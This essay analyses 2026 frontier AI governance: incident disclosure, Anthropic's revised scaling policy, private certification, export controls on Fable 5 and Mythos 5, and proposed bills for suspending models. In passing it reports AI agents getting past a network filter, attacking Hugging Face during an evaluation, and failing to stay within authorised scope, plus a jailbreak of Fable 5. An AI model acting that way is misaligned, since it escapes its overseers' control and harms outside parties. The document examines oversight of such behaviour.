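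Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The article also reports that AI companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Four days after OpenAI published the framework, an agent in a training run got past a network filter, and OpenAI made this public within five days. The improvement is encouraging, but this is a single case, and many people were watching the company at the time. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

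Governments knew less than these public statements might suggest. State law might not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit made public a figure of more than 80 losses of control, which NPR reports is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed. IBTimes UK points out that this is OpenAI's own count, and not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says no other incident it has identified was as severe as the one at Hugging Face, but outsiders can't check this without the full list. An auditor could test OpenAI's new disclosure promise by comparing its internal list of incidents with the public one.

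### When a plan gets in the way

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's risk plan. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published roadmaps and Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed several of the reports.

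One reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company may make nobody safer by stopping while a less careful one overtakes it. But the new condition is much harder to check, because an auditor can't tell whether Anthropic has a significant lead without knowing what its rivals have not yet released. The change also makes the policy easier to comply with, so perfect compliance is now weaker evidence of safety. SB 53 lets a company weaken its plan in this way as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

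OpenAI has recently done more to hold back its models. In August, before it had settled GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating, it paused any internal work on the model that was not under stronger controls. In September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a planned launch is better evidence of commitment than anything written in a plan. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

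OpenAI made these decisions soon after the Hugging Face attack, and by the time it shelved GPT-6.1, several attorneys general were investigating. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the restraint came from the plan rather than the pressure. An auditor could learn more from the internal record of each decision, including who wanted to launch, which rule blocked the launch and whether anyone proposed to change that rule.

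The most informative case would be a company holding back a profitable launch that its plan forbids, even though nobody outside knows about the danger. The public would rarely hear about such a case unless an evaluator was inside the company at the time and could publish what happened.

### Private certification and the lenient certifier

Dean Ball would have private organisations do much of this checking. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that legislators create a commission to license private certifiers. A developer could choose to join, and its certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. The commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke their licences. In April 2026, Ball named METR, Apollo and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples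 of organisations that could inspect developers.

If a customer misused a certified developer's model, the people harmed could no longer hold the developer liable under tort law. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise set the first standards for AI, one unusual case at a time.

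A developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection doesn't cover the developer's own use of its models. If a criminal used Tarnbrook's model Small to shut down a hospital, the hospital normally couldn't sue Tarnbrook. But Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. California could also bring its unfair competition claim, because the protection doesn't apply to consumer protection laws.

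For cyber-capable models, this leaves victims to bear much of the losses from misuse, and they may never find the criminal. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents with less than, say, $500 million of property damage. That wouldn't help the victims in the earlier example of 4,000 separate break-ins, because each break-in is far below the limit. Another of his options, which is better for these victims, is for courts to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let a victim win by proving otherwise. Ball warns that some developers might then not join.

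Developers might also choose the least demanding certifier. Ball answers that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because it could lose its own protection through another client's failure.

Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a strict certifier would cost Tarnbrook $40 million a year more than a lenient one, including the cost of delayed launches, and losing protection would cost it $800 million. The lenient certifier is cheaper if Tarnbrook thinks the yearly chance of revocation is below 5 percent (40 ÷ 800). The commission might well hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it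 only for serious misconduct, which makes the threat less likely to influence Tarnbrook.

Certifiers will also need to hire people who understand frontier AI, and many of those people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. Legislators could go further and have the commission assign a certifier to each developer at random. This would stop Tarnbrook from choosing a lenient certifier, but it would also end the competition for clients, which Ball expects to produce better and cheaper ways of checking.

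## What US law allows a government to restrict

Officials who find a model dangerous need legal authority to restrict it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic's foreign customers had never received a copy of either model. Export law provides a good basis for controlling the weights of such models but a much weaker one for controlling who may query them. No court has ruled on whether export law can be used to control who may query a model, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would settle the question.

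### A licence requirement for one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items, such as advanced chips, and the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the likely buyer or use is dangerous.

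BIS normally changes its rules by publishing new ones, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has often used these private letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national and a product that had needed no licence the day before.

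The department did not release the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

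Both are awkward legal bases for this order. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the letter required a licence worldwide, even for people with no connection to intelligence work. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

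The 2018 Act provides for interim controls on technologies that several departments have identified together after public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. He was contrasting the letter with ordinary licence applications, so his answer doesn't establish that officials skipped the identification step. The government could also point out that it asked for comments on AI as an emerging technology in 2018. A judge would still have to decide whether such a general request covers two models that didn't exist until 2026.

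### What Anthropic exported, if anything

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might treat as the export: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Emailing them to Toronto would clearly be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export. Giving the weights to an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who is an Indian citizen without a green card would therefore count as an export to India. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

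It is less clear that the regulations cover the models' answers. They define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a working exploit might qualify if the hacking tool it helps to build is itself controlled. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick identified no such item in his letter, and the licence requirement in the letter applies to the models, not to particular answers. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory could justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. The company and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do that.

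The June order therefore depended mainly on treating access as an export, which BIS's past statements make hard to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software over the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that a person must learn something about the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer doesn't see its weights, design or source code.

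The government can reply that access to the technology is more than theoretical, because a rival can gradually acquire some of it through distillation, which means training on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

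That comparison helps foreigners inside the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still require a licence. Someone distilling a model can also copy its abilities without reconstructing its weights. But if distillation was the concern, a limit on bulk use would have addressed it much better than a ban on all use by foreigners.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items it regulates. The bill was still pending in June. It suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted.

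BIS could clarify part of its position without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control in a holding category that the regulations keep for items not yet on the main list. Every developer would then know which technical features concern the government. Because a new entry would define only the item, it would not settle whether giving someone access to it counts as exporting it.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

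Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion claimed the order went beyond the powers granted by the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind American sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from government control.

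Legion dropped the case by 7 July, days after news that the government had lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). So no court has decided whether access to a hosted model is an export or whether the letter was lawful.

The next challenger will face the same difficulty, because BIS can withdraw a letter before a judge rules on it and send a similar one later. The 2018 Act also exempts most export decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, so a company would mostly have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch may prefer negotiating to suing.

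### Are weights and answers speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him to get an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three appeals judges held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. They also held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules were unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a decision, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

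The decision is weak precedent because the court withdrew it to let a larger panel rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before that panel ruled. A different appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it.

Weights are further from ordinary speech than Bernstein's program was, because nobody writes them line by line or can learn an idea by reading them. The *Bernstein* judges left open whether even object code is protected. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and a recording is still protected even though only a machine can read the disc.

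A model's answers look more like speech, and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to express it. But an exploit is also a tool, and in 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Courts are also unsure whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the answers of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. The government could probably defend a narrow rule against supplying working exploits to strangers fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with an order that also cut off translation and homework help.

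If courts treated access as speech, the June order's biggest weakness would be its procedure. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, a licensing body must decide quickly, get the dispute before a judge promptly and carry the burden of proof. The export rules don't require officials to prove their case to a judge in this way.

Laws that require published risk plans raise a milder problem, because they force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A state should find it easier to defend a law that requires a plan for testing hacking ability, because such a plan deals mostly with facts about a product.

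### Did Congress clearly give this power?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Deciding who may use the leading AI models would probably be such a power, and the 2018 Act does not mention hosted models.

The government would answer that Congress wrote the part on emerging technologies to cover things it could not foresee. It could also argue that national security is different. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied this rule to national security or foreign policy. In February 2026, the Court held that IEEPA did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the rule.

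The case for requiring clear authorisation from Congress depends partly on how much power the government claims. A judge might see an order that kept two models offline for less than three weeks as an ordinary, if clumsy, use of export law. The case is much stronger if the government's other actions in 2026 add up to a licensing system, as the Center for American Progress argues.

### Retaliation, favoured firms and secrecy

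The Center for American Progress describes how officials could abuse a secret system. They might name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and give it the newest model, while denying access to the Democratic National Committee. They might also require a model to avoid certain political content before allowing its release. These cases are hypothetical, but no public rule would clearly prevent them.

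Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon is a concrete example of the worry about retaliation. On 27 August, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

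Lin's ruling doesn't cover the June order, which came from another department under another law. It is reasonable to suspect that the order was retaliation against Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, and the Commerce Department restored access within three weeks. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company could have kept the restriction for longer.

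The government has good reasons to act quickly and keep some things secret. If it published the details of a jailbreak, criminals could use them before the developer fixed the problem. If it explained how it knew that a foreign intelligence service was using a model, it could expose a source. A new public rule can take months, but officials sent the June letter about a day after Amazon's call. Kessler told the committee the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

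Critics object to the kind of pressure shown in that last remark. Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), records Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. No statute requires a developer to consult officials about releases, so the department got something from an export dispute that Congress had not given it. Members of both parties questioned Kessler's approach at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that policy was being made by private letter, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

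BIS could keep the jailbreak evidence classified and still publish the threshold, the existence of an order and the conditions for lifting it.

A government would first have to choose between two kinds of threshold that Hoefer describes. It could restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The first test leads to fewer restrictions, but officials would need to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act before an ability spreads, but it covers many more models. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that other models could do the same things, which matters a great deal under the first test but hardly at all under the second.

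### Bills that would create a power to stop models

On 2 June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad discussion draft for comment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI, but a discussion draft gives officials no powers. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

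The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model because of an anticipated danger, under a procedure described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's rival bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the homeland security secretary act only after something has gone wrong.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
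|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary finding is enough for a provisional order | A "covered incident", such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million |
| Powers | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Any proportionate action, including cutting off users or shutting the system down |
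| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | None |
| Review | A fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order; then the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal | A request to the secretary within 48 hours, which doesn't pause the order; a petition to the Washington appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
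| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced on 23 July; not enacted | Introduced on 23 July; not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act protects against abuse much better than the Kill Switch Act does. Officials must state their reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives every order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary has five days to answer a developer's request, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. Congress would get a report on each order, but the bill doesn't make orders expire.

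Neither bill would clearly have authorised the June order. The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had not caused $100 million of damage, and nobody had lost control of the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to find a material risk that a single incident would meet the casualty or damage thresholds used in the state laws. They could have argued this more easily for Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards.

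The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on the state laws in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that helps someone build a cyber weapon. The definition still leaves out thousands of smaller break-ins by different criminals. The word "imminent" is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Officials could therefore argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away.

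The bill also excludes harm from information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. A developer couldn't use this exclusion just by showing that a competitor's model provides similar information, so Anthropic's defence from June would be weaker.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. BIS might get around this by sending the June letter again and citing only the danger that Chinese military intelligence would use the model.

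The Kill Switch Act excludes events during "structured testing", which leaves a gap for accidents inside companies. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, but the text is unclear on this.

The FRONTIER Act covers only models above 10^26 operations, so the invented company Tarnbrook could keep selling Small, the better of its models at hacking. The Kill Switch Act would probably also exclude Small, because it covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop.

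A provisional order followed by one final order could last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is near the lower end of the estimated lag between closed and open-weight models, so a longer restriction would often add little protection. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

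The Center for American Progress wants the government to have a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly an override by Congress. It calls the two bills early attempts at this. It would extend these protections to open-weight models and apply them whichever legal authority officials used, which would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves for export controls.

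Congress's power to override an order is the hardest part to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so overriding an order that the president supports would normally take two-thirds of each chamber. Congress could avoid this by making every order expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it.

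### Why published weights escape

The export regulations generally exclude technology and software that are already public. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception for Fable 5, since so many people had access to it. That argument is weak because Anthropic never published the model's weights, and it would be much stronger for an open-weight model.

In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced closed models to the export control list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement and that the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't currently enforce it. The rule may therefore require a licence from a developer that keeps its weights secret and screens its customers, but not from one that releases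 the same weights to everybody.

Under the First Amendment, a researcher who wants to publish model weights resembles Bernstein more closely than a company selling hosted access does. The government therefore has the weakest legal case for requiring a check before weights are published, even though the policy argument for a check is strongest there because publication can't be undone.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right points. The best point is before a model is published, when Congress could require either the advance notice suggested earlier or a licence with a deadline and quick access to a judge. Officials can also limit exports of the chips developers need for training, and require American companies to guard their weights and watch for distillation.

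After a model is published, the government can still put pressure on companies that host or distribute it. American officials have discussed liability for companies that host Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. An essay in Tech Policy Press also calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have the same kind of duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

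The government might rely on an existing emergency order about foreign communications technology. According to Harvard Law Review, this order is a poor basis for restricting Fable 5 because it is about imports. For the same reason, it should fit a Chinese model better. The government could also try sanctions under IEEPA, but that law exempts informational materials, and the exemption is easier to claim for something anyone can download. Even a successful ban would mostly affect law-abiding American companies, since criminals could still get the weights from foreign websites.

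### Foreign developers and allies

A developer in Beijing with no American office, customers or assets can ignore a US demand for a risk plan as easily as a US restriction on its model. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but officials can't collect a fine or inspect a laboratory without some way to compel the company.

The export limits that China's commerce ministry has reportedly discussed could slow the spread of open weights more than any law Congress could pass. Beijing would presumably impose them to protect a Chinese advantage rather than American hospitals. The discussions are not evidence that limits are coming.

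The June order also gave America's allies a reason to want models that the US government can't switch off. Bracy collected the first reactions in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off.

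The European Commission and Canada had published plans for more technological independence shortly before the order, so the order strengthened an existing movement. Lutnick's second letter did little to reassure them. It let foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but those organisations were American, according to Anthropic.
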